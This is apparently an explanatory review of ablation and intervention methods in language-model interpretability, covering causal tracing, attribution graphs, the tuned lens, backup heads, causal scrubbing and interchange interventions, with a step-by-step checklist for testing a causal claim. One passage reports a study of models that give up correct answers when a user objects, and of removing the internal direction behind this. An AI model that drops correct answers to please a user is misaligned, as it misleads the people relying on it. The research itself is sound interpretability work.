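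Suppose restoring an early state normally raises the probability of "Seattle" from 1% to 9%, but only to 2% when the MLP outputs are held fixed. Seven of the eight percentage points then depend on the MLPs' response to the restored state. Meng and colleagues saw this kind of loss for states in the lowest layers. States in higher layers kept most of their effect, presumably because they already contained the MLPs' contribution. Freezing the attention outputs at the same token produced no such pattern.

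They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the last token. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) repeats the test on GPT-J and also finds a large loss only when the MLPs are frozen. Unlike in GPT-2 XL, the earliest attention layers in GPT-J have a strong effect at the subject's last token. Without the frozen runs, a researcher might have concluded that those layers recall the fact. The paper suggests that they help the model recognise a name made up of several tokens.

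The frozen test supports the claim that an early state restores the answer mainly through the MLPs at that token. It doesn't show that the model would get the fact wrong without those MLPs, since other components might supply the information. Showing that would require ablating the MLPs on an undamaged prompt and rerunning the later layers.

The test also doesn't show which layer's weights store the fact. Researchers often restore several neighbouring layers at once, and *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) uses five by default, so a peak at one layer describes a range of layers. The paper also reports surprising differences between this way of locating facts and the results of editing them. Meng and colleagues earlier edited the weights of one middle MLP layer and then ran the whole model, which gave the new answer for 99.8% of the edited statements in one test. A successful edit shows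 that the layer can supply a fact, but not that the model originally stored it there.

A weakness in a more recent method shows why freezing suits questions about mediation. *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability* (2026) starts from a corrupted prompt and restores an earlier component, first alone and then together with a later one. It treats a large extra gain from restoring both as a sign that the later component carries part of the earlier one's effect. But suppose the later component depends only on the earlier one and carries its entire effect. Restoring the earlier component then restores the later one too, so restoring both adds nothing and the score is zero. Freezing the later component at its corrupted value while restoring the earlier one would correctly show the mediation, because the earlier component's effect would disappear.

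### Attribution graphs

Meng and colleagues froze one type of component at one token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) freezes parts of every layer to draw an attribution graph, which shows how the tokens of one prompt lead to the model's next word. The paper covers an 18-layer research model and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

They first train a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates the MLP layers using features. Only a few of its millions of features are active at any token, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as the name of a sport. For each prompt, they then build a copy of the model with features in place of MLP neurons. They add whatever the features fail to reproduce to the copy as a constant. The attention weights and the normalisation's scale factors also keep their clean-run values, so the copy gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt.

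These choices make the direct effect of one feature on another linear. If an attention head's weights can't change, doubling what a feature writes also doubles what the head passes on from it. Dividing by a fixed scale factor is linear too. The MLPs would still be nonlinear, but the features and the constants have replaced them. The input to feature $t$ is therefore a sum,

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

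where $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature and $w_{s \to t}$ combines every route from it to $t$ through the residual stream and the attention heads. Token embeddings and the constants contribute terms of the same kind. Each term is one edge of the graph.

Suppose a feature is active only when its input exceeds 0.4, and three earlier features contribute 0.6, 0.5 and −0.2 to that input. The total is 0.9, so the feature is active. Removing the first contribution lowers the input by exactly 0.6, to 0.3, which is below the threshold. The feature's activation therefore falls from 0.9 to zero, and whatever depends on it changes as well. The edge gives the right direct effect on the input, but finding the later effects requires running the features again.

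The graph also can't explain why a head attended to a particular word. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" straight to the prediction and omits the important step, that the head attended to "Sally" because it followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but not to the model's knowledge that 1945 is correct. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this makes the graphs "essentially useless".

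The graph normally leaves out features that are inactive in the clean run, including any that would activate and compensate after an ablation. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for these by ablating active features and recording which others activate.

An attention head's score for a word depends on both a query and a key, so explaining attention requires pairs of features. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through interactions between these pairs and adds the interactions to attribution graphs.

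How much of an edit's effect is missed by freezing attention depends on the edit. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, patching whole hidden states kept 90% of its effect when the attention weights were fixed. The same paper cites a 2026 experiment by Cheng and colleagues, in which steering a model's refusals lost only 8.83% of its performance when they froze all attention scores. But edits along learned directions had an additional effect, which *Whose Effect Is It?* calls "off-route", that ran largely through changes in attention weights.

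The softmax helps explain the difference. For a small attention weight $\alpha$ to become large, its score has to rise by about $\log(1/\alpha)$. A weight of 1%, for example, needs a rise of about 4.6 to reach roughly 50%. A learned direction can raise the score that much where patching the whole state doesn't. Freezing attention may therefore be reasonable when patching the whole state, but it may remove much of a learned direction's effect.

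### Interventions that hold a range of layers fixed

Ameisen and colleagues test their graphs by changing features in the original model. One feature can write to many layers, and adding its vector at each of them would count some of its effect twice, because a change at layer 2 already affects what layer 3 computes. They avoid this with a method they call constrained patching.

1. Choose a range of layers, such as 1 to 5.
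2. Starting from the clean run, calculate what the MLP outputs in that range would be if only the chosen feature's contribution changed.
3. Hold the MLP outputs in the range at those values.
4. Run the model from the end of the range, keeping the attention weights at their clean values.

If the feature is in layer 1, the change can reach a feature in layer 3, but the resulting change in that feature can't affect the MLPs in layers 4 and 5. Iterative patching instead recomputes the features within the range, so a change in one can affect the others. This includes more of the consequences, but errors accumulate as the method repeatedly converts hidden states to features and back. The result is also harder to attribute to one edge of the graph.

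The answer depends partly on how many layers are held fixed. When the 18-layer model is given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", it completes the acronym with "DAG". Features for "Analytics" contribute mostly through features in layer 13 and beyond that promote the right letters. If those layers are held fixed, the features in them can't respond, and suppressing the "Analytics" features should have less effect. If every layer is held fixed, all the MLP outputs are set in advance, so the experiment can't test how they respond to the suppression.

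A test of a direct edge is almost certain to succeed under these conditions, because it repeats the linear calculation that produced the edge. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the informative tests are further downstream. If the graph shows that feature A activates B, and B activates C, suppressing A will lower B almost automatically, but it may not lower C. In their case studies, they usually chose the range that gave the largest effect on the output, so those results are better evidence that an effect exists than of its typical size.

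Ameisen and colleagues also ablated every feature in the graph on 20 prompts, using constrained patching over three layers. The graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. In another test, they made the same edits in the original model and in the copy built from features. One layer later, the resulting changes in the hidden states had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew over further layers, especially in the size of the changes. They suspect that the copy's fixed normalisation factors cause this, since the original model rescales its hidden state after an edit and the copy doesn't.

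The attention weights were also frozen in the original model, so the 0.8 does not measure agreement with a full rerun. An attribution graph supports claims about how much one feature contributes to another, given where the model attended on that prompt. To claim that the answer depends on a feature, a researcher has to change the feature and recompute attention, normalisation and the MLPs.

### The tuned lens

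The tuned lens replaces the later layers with a learned linear map and offset, so the final normalisation receives $Ah + b$ instead of the hidden state $h$. Subtracting a vector $d$ from $h$ changes $Ah + b$ by $-Ad$, whatever the prompt. The lens can therefore reflect what later layers do on average, but not a backup head that responds only when something is missing.

The lens may also rely on different information than the model does. It learns from unedited states, in which two properties might nearly always occur together, so it could use one while the later layers use the other. Belrose and colleagues checked for this by comparing how the same edits affect the lens and the model.

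They searched for the direction whose removal changed the lens's prediction most, then for the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. They measured change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and larger the more they differ. They then replaced the component of the model's hidden states along each direction with its average value and ran the remaining layers.

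At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the directions' effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model. The model was somewhat more sensitive, and even the directions that mattered least to the lens changed the model's prediction by at least 0.002 bits. This is possibly because Belrose and colleagues edited every token position at once. The model's later attention layers could combine those changes, while the lens reads each position separately.

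Two edits of equal size can favour different words, so Belrose and colleagues also compared the direction of the change. At each layer of Pythia-160M, they took the ten most influential directions and replaced that part of the hidden state with its value from another text, one token at a time. They call the resulting change in the lens's prediction the stimulus $S$ and the change in the model's final prediction the response $R$. Both are changes in log-probabilities. Their measure of agreement is a cosine similarity that gives more weight to likely words:

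$$\mathrm{sim}(S,R) = \frac{\langle S, R\rangle_w}{\lVert S\rVert_w\,\lVert R\rVert_w}$$

Agreement was higher in later layers, where less computation remains, and somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

Neither measure can detect self-repair that shrinks every effect by the same proportion, and nor can the correlation between direct attribution and ablation. Suppose an edit lowers the log-odds of "dog" against "cat" by 1.0 in the lens but by only 0.3 in the model, and changes nothing else. The cosine similarity is still 1, because the two changes point the same way.

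The tuned lens can therefore support claims about what a linear readout can predict from a given layer and how an edit changes that prediction. Because the rank correlation is high, the lens is also a reasonable guide to which of the directions it uses are worth testing in the full model. But Belrose and colleagues chose the directions by their effect on the lens, so the comparison provides less evidence about information that only the later layers use. Those layers must be run to find that information or to measure how much an edit changes the final prediction.

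## Which tests should a causal claim from ablation pass?

The result of an ablation can have several explanations, and each calls for a different test. If the logit of the correct answer falls, the simplest explanation is that the removed component helped to produce that answer. Alternatively, the code may have removed something else, any removal of that size may have done as much damage, or the component may help in a different way than the researcher thinks. If the logit doesn't fall, the component may be irrelevant, or another one may have taken its place.

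### Running both kinds of ablation

The difference between a frozen and a recomputed ablation measures the later layers' response only if both use the same prompts, replacement values and output measure. With resample ablation, for example, using a different random draw for each would add a difference that doesn't come from the later layers. Comparing the results prompt by prompt also helps, because compensation on some prompts and extra damage on others can cancel out in an average.

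| Frozen effect | Recomputed effect | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | The component writes towards the answer and later layers don't make up for its loss, or any removal of that size would do as much damage |
| Large | Small | Later layers compensate for the loss, or they already cancelled the component's contribution in the clean run |
| Small | Large | Later layers need what the component writes, or the replacement value disrupts them |
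| Small | Small | The model doesn't use the component for this prediction, something else can replace it, or its effects through different later components cancel out |

If only the frozen effect is large, the next step is to look for backup components, and varying the strength of the ablation can help distinguish compensation from cancellation. If only the recomputed effect is large, the researcher can try another replacement value or freeze the later components that might carry the effect. The result is hardest to interpret when both effects are small, because a single ablation can't distinguish an unused component from a replaceable one.

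"Large" here has to mean large compared with the model's lead and with the effects of control ablations.

### Errors in the code and the metric

Huang audited code that used a hook (a function that intercepts values while the model runs) to zero an attention head. But the hook acted after the output matrix had mixed the heads, so it didn't remove any single head. The corrected hook zeroes the head's values just before that matrix.

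Huang measured how much this mattered in GPT-2 small, using lists of four common words followed by the first three again, so that the fourth word was the correct continuation. Across all 144 heads, the effects measured with the faulty and corrected hooks had a correlation of only 0.057, and no head ranked in the top five with both hooks. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001 and the top fives again had no heads in common. The faulty results wouldn't have looked suspicious, because the faulty hook also changes the logits and produces a ranking.

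Huang's code now automatically checks before each experiment that the hook zeroes only the requested head and that removing the hook restores the original output exactly. Frozen ablation allows another check, because the contributions of all the components should sum to the clean logit when the normalisation scale is fixed.

A correct ablation can still appear to do nothing if the metric has no room to change. GPT-2 small completed 99.5% of Huang's lists correctly but none of 200 additions of numbers up to 20, so accuracy on the additions could not fall. On the lists, an ablation could make the right word much less likely without changing which word ranked first. Huang therefore selected and tested heads using the log-probability of the correct answer, which averaged −0.83 nats on the lists and −7.44 on the additions and could still change in both cases. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block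 Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of a vision model, identifies three choices that affect such results and that researchers often leave implicit: the metric, the replacement value and the reference distribution.

### Would removing something else do the same?

Five of 144 heads will always show the largest effects, even if all the differences are noise, so Huang selected five heads on half of the lists and measured them on the other half. The ranking of all the heads was almost the same on both halves (rank correlation 0.974). On the second half, removing one of the selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, which cuts its probability by about a third.

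Huang compared the five selected heads with 1,000 random sets of five heads from the whole model, and with 1,000 sets that had the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set. The average effects were 0.029 and 0.051 nats, and none of the 2,000 sets had as large an effect as the selected heads. Matching the layers matters because four of the five selected heads are in the first two layers, where an ablation can damage the computation in every later layer.

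These controls show that the five heads matter more than others for completing the lists, but not that they specialise in copying. To test that, Huang subtracted each head's effect on the additions from its effect on the lists. The difference was 0.139 nats for the selected heads, and about 8% of random sets had a difference at least as large ($p = 0.078$). Huang then ran a larger test with 500 examples per task, having decided in advance to report the result either way. The difference shrank to 0.056 nats, which about 27% of random sets matched or exceeded ($p = 0.274$). The selected heads in DistilGPT2 did pass this test, with a difference of 0.492 nats.

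The addition problems are a weak comparison because the model can't solve them, so any fall in log-probability is for an answer it would not have given anyway. A task that GPT-2 small performs well without copying would have been a better test. Huang also used only zero ablation, so an unnatural replacement value could explain part of the effect. The evidence for GPT-2 small therefore supports the claim that ablating the heads has a larger effect than ablating matched controls, but not that the heads contribute specifically to copying. Huang doesn't claim to have found how the heads work.

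The same problem affects searches for features with a particular meaning. In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó (2026) searched six models for features that detect grammatical errors. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared the features' activity on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, then zeroed the features that were more active on the ungrammatical sentences. If these features detect errors, the ablation should meet three criteria.

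1. It makes ungrammatical sentences more likely, by more than zeroing random features does.
2. It leaves the likelihood of grammatical sentences almost unchanged.
3. It favours the ungrammatical sentence of each pair over the grammatical one, again by more than zeroing random features does.

GPT-2 small met the first criterion for 11 of 13 kinds of grammatical error, and two of the Gemma models met it for all 13. But GPT-2 small met all three criteria in the same layer for only two kinds of error, and the results were statistically significant for one of them. No other model met all three in the same layer for more than one kind. For subject–verb agreement, ablation in layer 10 of GPT-2 small raised the log-likelihood of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26 and that of grammatical ones by 0.23. The ablation therefore made sentences in general more likely, with little preference for ungrammatical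 ones.

The third criterion is stricter than it sounds because Hardy and Padó calculate it from the likelihoods of the two sentences after the ablation, not from how much each likelihood changed. The features can therefore fail it if the grammatical sentence was much more likely to begin with. But the second criterion alone ruled out most of the candidates.

### Did a backup take over?

If a recomputed ablation has little effect, a backup component may have compensated for the loss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that measuring each component separately in the intact model isn't always enough to identify such a backup. A completely inactive backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as an irrelevant component. Researchers can distinguish the two only after removing whatever the backup replaces.

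The paper's method starts from a set $S$ of components that the researcher already suspects have backups, such as the three name-copying heads in GPT-2 small.

1. Run the model once intact and once without $S$, and save the logits, $\pi$ and $\pi_S$.
2. Ablate a candidate $u$ in the intact model, which gives $\pi_u$.
3. Ablate $S$ and $u$ together, which gives $\pi_{S,u}$.
4. Calculate how much the effect of ablating $u$ grows when $S$ is missing:

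$$\mathrm{score}(u) = E(\pi_S - \pi_{S,u}) - E(\pi - \pi_u)$$

5. Repeat for every candidate and rank them by score.

Here $E$ measures the size of a change in the logits as the variance of that change across the vocabulary, weighted by each token's probability in the clean run and averaged over prompts. Adding the same number to every logit therefore counts as no change. A component that matters equally with and without $S$ scores zero, however important it is.

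Wang and colleagues had already identified eight backup heads for this task, so the paper could test whether the method finds them among the 141 remaining heads. The method scored 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. Ranking heads by their effect after the removal, without subtracting their effect before it, scored 0.758.

To test whether any equally damaging ablation would make the same eight heads stand out, the paper searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 sets that best matched the name-copying heads in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. Using these sets as $S$ gave an average score of 0.40, so finding the backups depends on removing the heads they replace. Rescaling by the final normalisation doesn't explain the result either, because fixing the normalisation scales raised the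 score to 0.983.

Freezing the selected heads at their clean outputs then tested whether they carry out the repair. With the three name-copying heads removed, freezing the eight highest-scoring heads lowered the margin between the names by a further 0.90 logits. Freezing the eight documented backups lowered it by 0.57, and freezing eight random heads by 0.27, with wide variation between runs. The method therefore seems to select some heads that contribute to the repair but aren't on the original list.

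A simpler method, which requires knowing which two answers to compare, did slightly better at finding the documented backups. It ranks heads by how much their direct contribution to the margin changed after the ablation. It scored 0.971, although Wang and colleagues had identified the backups in a similar way. The new method can be used without knowing the answers, but its scores were much less informative across a wider range of tasks. They agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank agreement was only 0.123.

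### Did a later layer write the information again?

Later layers can also undo an erasure by recomputing the missing property. Concept scrubbing addresses this by fitting a new edit at every layer. A simpler method removes one fixed direction $u$ by replacing each hidden state $h$ with $h - (h \cdot u)\,u$ at the start, middle and end of every layer. If a later layer writes along $u$ again, the next edit removes what it wrote.

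In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) used this method to study why language models give up correct answers when a user objects. They asked trivia questions, replied to the answers with remarks such as "That doesn't sound right to me", and recorded the hidden state just before the model responded. For each question where the model sometimes held firm and sometimes switched to a wrong answer, they subtracted the average state before it held firm from the average state before it switched. They then averaged these differences to get the capitulation direction.

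Before testing a direction causally, they measured how well it predicted the outcome on questions left out of the fit, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The score had to be at least 0.70 and higher than the score with shuffled labels. They then removed the direction at every layer and measured how often the model switched to a wrong answer on new questions.

| Model | Prediction score | Wrong switches without ablation | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
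|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the ablation prevented about a quarter of the switches. Aamir and Bin Adil use the smallest model, whose direction had failed the prediction test, as a negative control. They interpret the absence of a clear effect there as evidence that the method doesn't simply disrupt models. This evidence is limited because the control's interval includes a reduction of 4.8 points, so it can't rule out an effect as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. The control is also a different model, and removing random directions from Qwen2.5-7B itself would test more directly whether that model tolerates such edits.

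The Llama result is more informative because its interval excludes a reduction of 4.8 points. But the ablation software made Llama repeat itself in 13% of responses, with or without the ablation, compared with under 1% in ordinary use. Both runs used the same software, so the comparison is still fair, but it may not reflect how the model normally behaves.

Removing a direction at every layer makes it harder to tell where the model uses it. If removal at one layer has no effect but removal at every layer does, the model may rebuild the direction after the single-layer edit, or it may use the direction at a different layer. The model can also still store the same property along another direction, so the researcher still has to train new classifiers on the edited states to check for this.

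### Does the component do what the hypothesis describes?

An effect that passes these tests shows that part of the model matters, but a hypothesis usually also describes what that part represents. Interchange interventions test that description by replacing an internal value with the value from another input, rerunning the later layers, and checking whether the answer changes as predicted.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. The hypothesis is that the network first calculates $x + y$ at some internal location and then adds $z$. To test this, a researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3), but replaces the value at that location with its value from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, whereas other hypotheses predict different outputs.

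| What the location supplies to the rest of the network | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 |
| Only $x$ | 9 |
| $x + y$ | 12 |
| The finished sum | 15 |

Zeroing the location could make the output wrong in any of the last three cases, so it couldn't tell them apart. A classifier might also find $x + y$ at a location that the network doesn't use, but the swap would then leave the output at 6.

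*Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the share of swaps after which the network and the hypothesis give the same output. This can be much lower than ordinary accuracy. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that gives the right answer on all four possible inputs to a logic problem but computes the right answers differently from the hypothesis. There are 32 possible swaps, 16 ordered pairs of inputs for each of two internal variables. The network's output differs from the hypothesis's on six of them, so it scores 81.25%. The formal definition in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) is stricter than any score from a sample of swaps because it requires agreement for every input and every intervention.

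Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests a more detailed hypothesis, including its claims about what doesn't matter. It starts from a diagram of the components that matter, what each one represents and which earlier components it uses. The researcher works backwards from the output, replacing everything the hypothesis allows to be replaced.

1. Choose a prompt and a component that the hypothesis treats as important.
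2. Replace its output with one from another prompt for which the diagram gives the same value. If the hypothesis is that a head only carries the name "Mary", any other prompt in which it should carry "Mary" will do.
3. Replace the inputs that the hypothesis treats as unimportant with values from a random prompt.
4. Do the same for whatever feeds into each important component, using new prompts each time.
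5. Measure how much of the model's performance remains.

Path patching tests only which routes through a model matter, while causal scrubbing also tests what information they carry. Redwood Research applied causal scrubbing to a small transformer that judges whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. On a scale where 100% is the original model's loss and 0% is the loss with shuffled labels, two versions of the hypothesis about how the model works scored 88% and 84%, and a more detailed one that combined them scored 72%. In a two-layer language model, the standard account of induction heads scored 35%. Allowing the heads to compare three consecutive words and use several other sources of information raised this to 86%.

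A high score doesn't guarantee that the hypothesis is complete. If two properties nearly always occur together in the data, causal scrubbing can't show which one a component represents. A hypothesis can also score too well by leaving out components that suppress the answer, such as the copy-suppression heads in GPT-2 small. Scrubbing replaces their outputs with ones from random prompts, which removes the suppression and improves performance. That gain can hide the fact that the hypothesis also leaves out a useful component.

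Intermediate scores are hard to interpret too. One of the method's developers wrote a few months later that they didn't know what scores such as 20% or 50% meant, and suggested judging an explanation by whether it helps with a practical task, such as finding inputs that fool the model.

Researchers sometimes use a weaker test because causal scrubbing is so demanding. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the circuits (sets of components that carry out a task together) did not fully pass causal scrubbing. The paper instead mean-ablates everything outside a circuit to test whether the circuit is sufficient, and separately ablates the circuit to test whether it is necessary. The paper argues that an unnatural state should harm performance much more often than it helps, so mean ablation is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. According to *Understanding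 AI from the Inside*, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60% to 80% of the variance in behaviour.

### How much damage should the missing information cause?

A model that loses a piece of information might still predict well from what remains. If it does worse than the best prediction the remaining information allows, the ablation has measured more than the value of the lost information. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) built a small language model for which they could calculate that best prediction.

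The model reads facts such as "The holder of football is Jeff" and "Jeff is in the room". One module can read only who holds each object, and another only where each person is. They exchange information through a single shared channel, the workspace. To answer "Where is the football?", the location module needs the holder's name from the other module. He and Wu ablated the channel in three ways and compared the results with the best score possible from only the question and the answering module's own memory. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 512 for four versions of the model.

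| Version | Channel intact | Best possible from memory alone | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 332 | 271 | 117 | 115 | 114 |
| A2 | 332 | 271 | 120 | 120 | 108 |
| B1 | 360 | 238 | 129 | 131 | 120 |
| B2 | 404 | 238 | 140 | 118 | 114 |

A1 would have lost 61 correct answers after the ablation if it had made the best use of its memory. It lost between 215 and 218, depending on which of the three replacement values was used. Most of the loss came from the model's poor use of its memory without the channel, rather than from the missing information. Similar results from several replacement values therefore do not prove that an ablation measures only lost information.

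The methods differed on questions that the answering module could answer alone. Zero and mean ablation changed the number of correct answers by at most 17, while resample ablation reduced it by 8 to 76. Resampling inserts a message about a different question, which can lead the module to a wrong answer on a question it could have answered without any message.

Researchers usually can't calculate such a limit for an ordinary transformer, because no single channel carries all the information between its parts. A rougher reference point can still help, such as the token-frequency predictor that did better than Pythia-6.9B did after concept scrubbing.

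He and Wu also show how ablation can miss information that the model uses. They transplanted a message from one input into another, chosen so that each possible use of the message would give a different answer. In the input that received the message, Jeff has the football in the room and Bill is in the hospital. In the input it came from, Bill has the football in the kitchen. The location module should answer "room" if it doesn't use the new message, "kitchen" if the message contains a finished answer, and "hospital" if the message identifies Bill and the module looks up his location in its own memory.

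In four versions trained on more data, 97.2% of answers matched this last prediction, compared with 0.4% without the transplant. He and Wu then left the new message in place but held the module's final memory queries at their clean values. This restored the original output in 2,047 of 2,048 cases, so the message affects the output by changing what the module looks up.

They also trained two versions with a second route between the modules. These models used the workspace, even though they could nearly always answer correctly without it. Transplanting a message changed 76 and 134 answers to the one that depends on both modules, compared with 3 and 2 for random noise of the same size. Zeroing the workspace now removed only 22 and 6 of 512 correct answers, which on its own would suggest that the models hardly used it.

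The test also works in a pretrained transformer when the researcher knows where one piece of information feeds into another. He and Wu had Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct generate a name and later look it up in a table of codes. Transplanting the representation of another name raised the number of answers matching the predicted code from 12 to 71 out of 128.

### Taking one claim through the tests

Suppose a researcher claims that a model uses property Z at layer $k$ to predict the next token. Z is whether the subject is singular or plural, $k$ is layer 20 of 32, and the prompt is "The boy that holds the keys". The researcher ablates Z from the hidden state at the last token and measures the margin between the logits of "goes" and "go". The researcher fits the ablation on one set of prompts and tests it on another.

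1. Check the intervention. The hook should change only the chosen hidden state, and removing it should restore the original output exactly. If either check fails, none of the later results can be interpreted.

2. Erase the subject's number from the state, then train new linear and nonlinear classifiers on the result. If a classifier can still read the number, the absence of an effect in the next step would mean little, because the model may be able to read it too.

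3. Run frozen and recomputed ablations on the same prompts. If only the recomputed effect is large, the claim may still be true, with later layers using the number to choose the verb. If only the frozen effect is large, the later layers probably compensate or already cancel the contribution. If neither is large, the model may not use the number here, or it may have another copy.

4. Repeat the ablation with random directions, matching both the number of dimensions and the size of the change. If these do as much damage, the effect isn't evidence about grammatical number. Then test predictions that don't depend on it, such as a choice between two past-tense verbs. If the original edit harms those as well, it has probably removed something more general.

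5. If the recomputed effect is small, erase the number at every layer from 20 onwards, and at earlier tokens as well. An effect that appears only now supports the claim that the model uses the subject's number somewhere, but not that it depends on the copy at layer 20. If there is still no effect, ablate the heads that seem to read the number and use conditional co-ablation to look for backups. Finding one would mean that a component can be dispensable and still do the work in the clean run.

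6. Replace the part of the state that encodes number with the same part from a prompt with a plural subject, such as "The boys that hold the keys". The model should now move towards "go". If the margin shrinks but other words become likely instead, the edit may have disrupted the prediction without changing the subject's number. If the model does move towards "go", a naturalness check and a series of smaller doses can help to show whether the edit worked through the model's usual mechanism.

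7. To claim that number is the only thing the choice of verb takes from this state, replace the whole state with one from another prompt with a singular subject. The margin should stay about the same. If it falls, the choice also depends on something else in the state, or the new state conflicts with the rest of the prompt. The weaker claim, that the model uses number among other things, could still be true.
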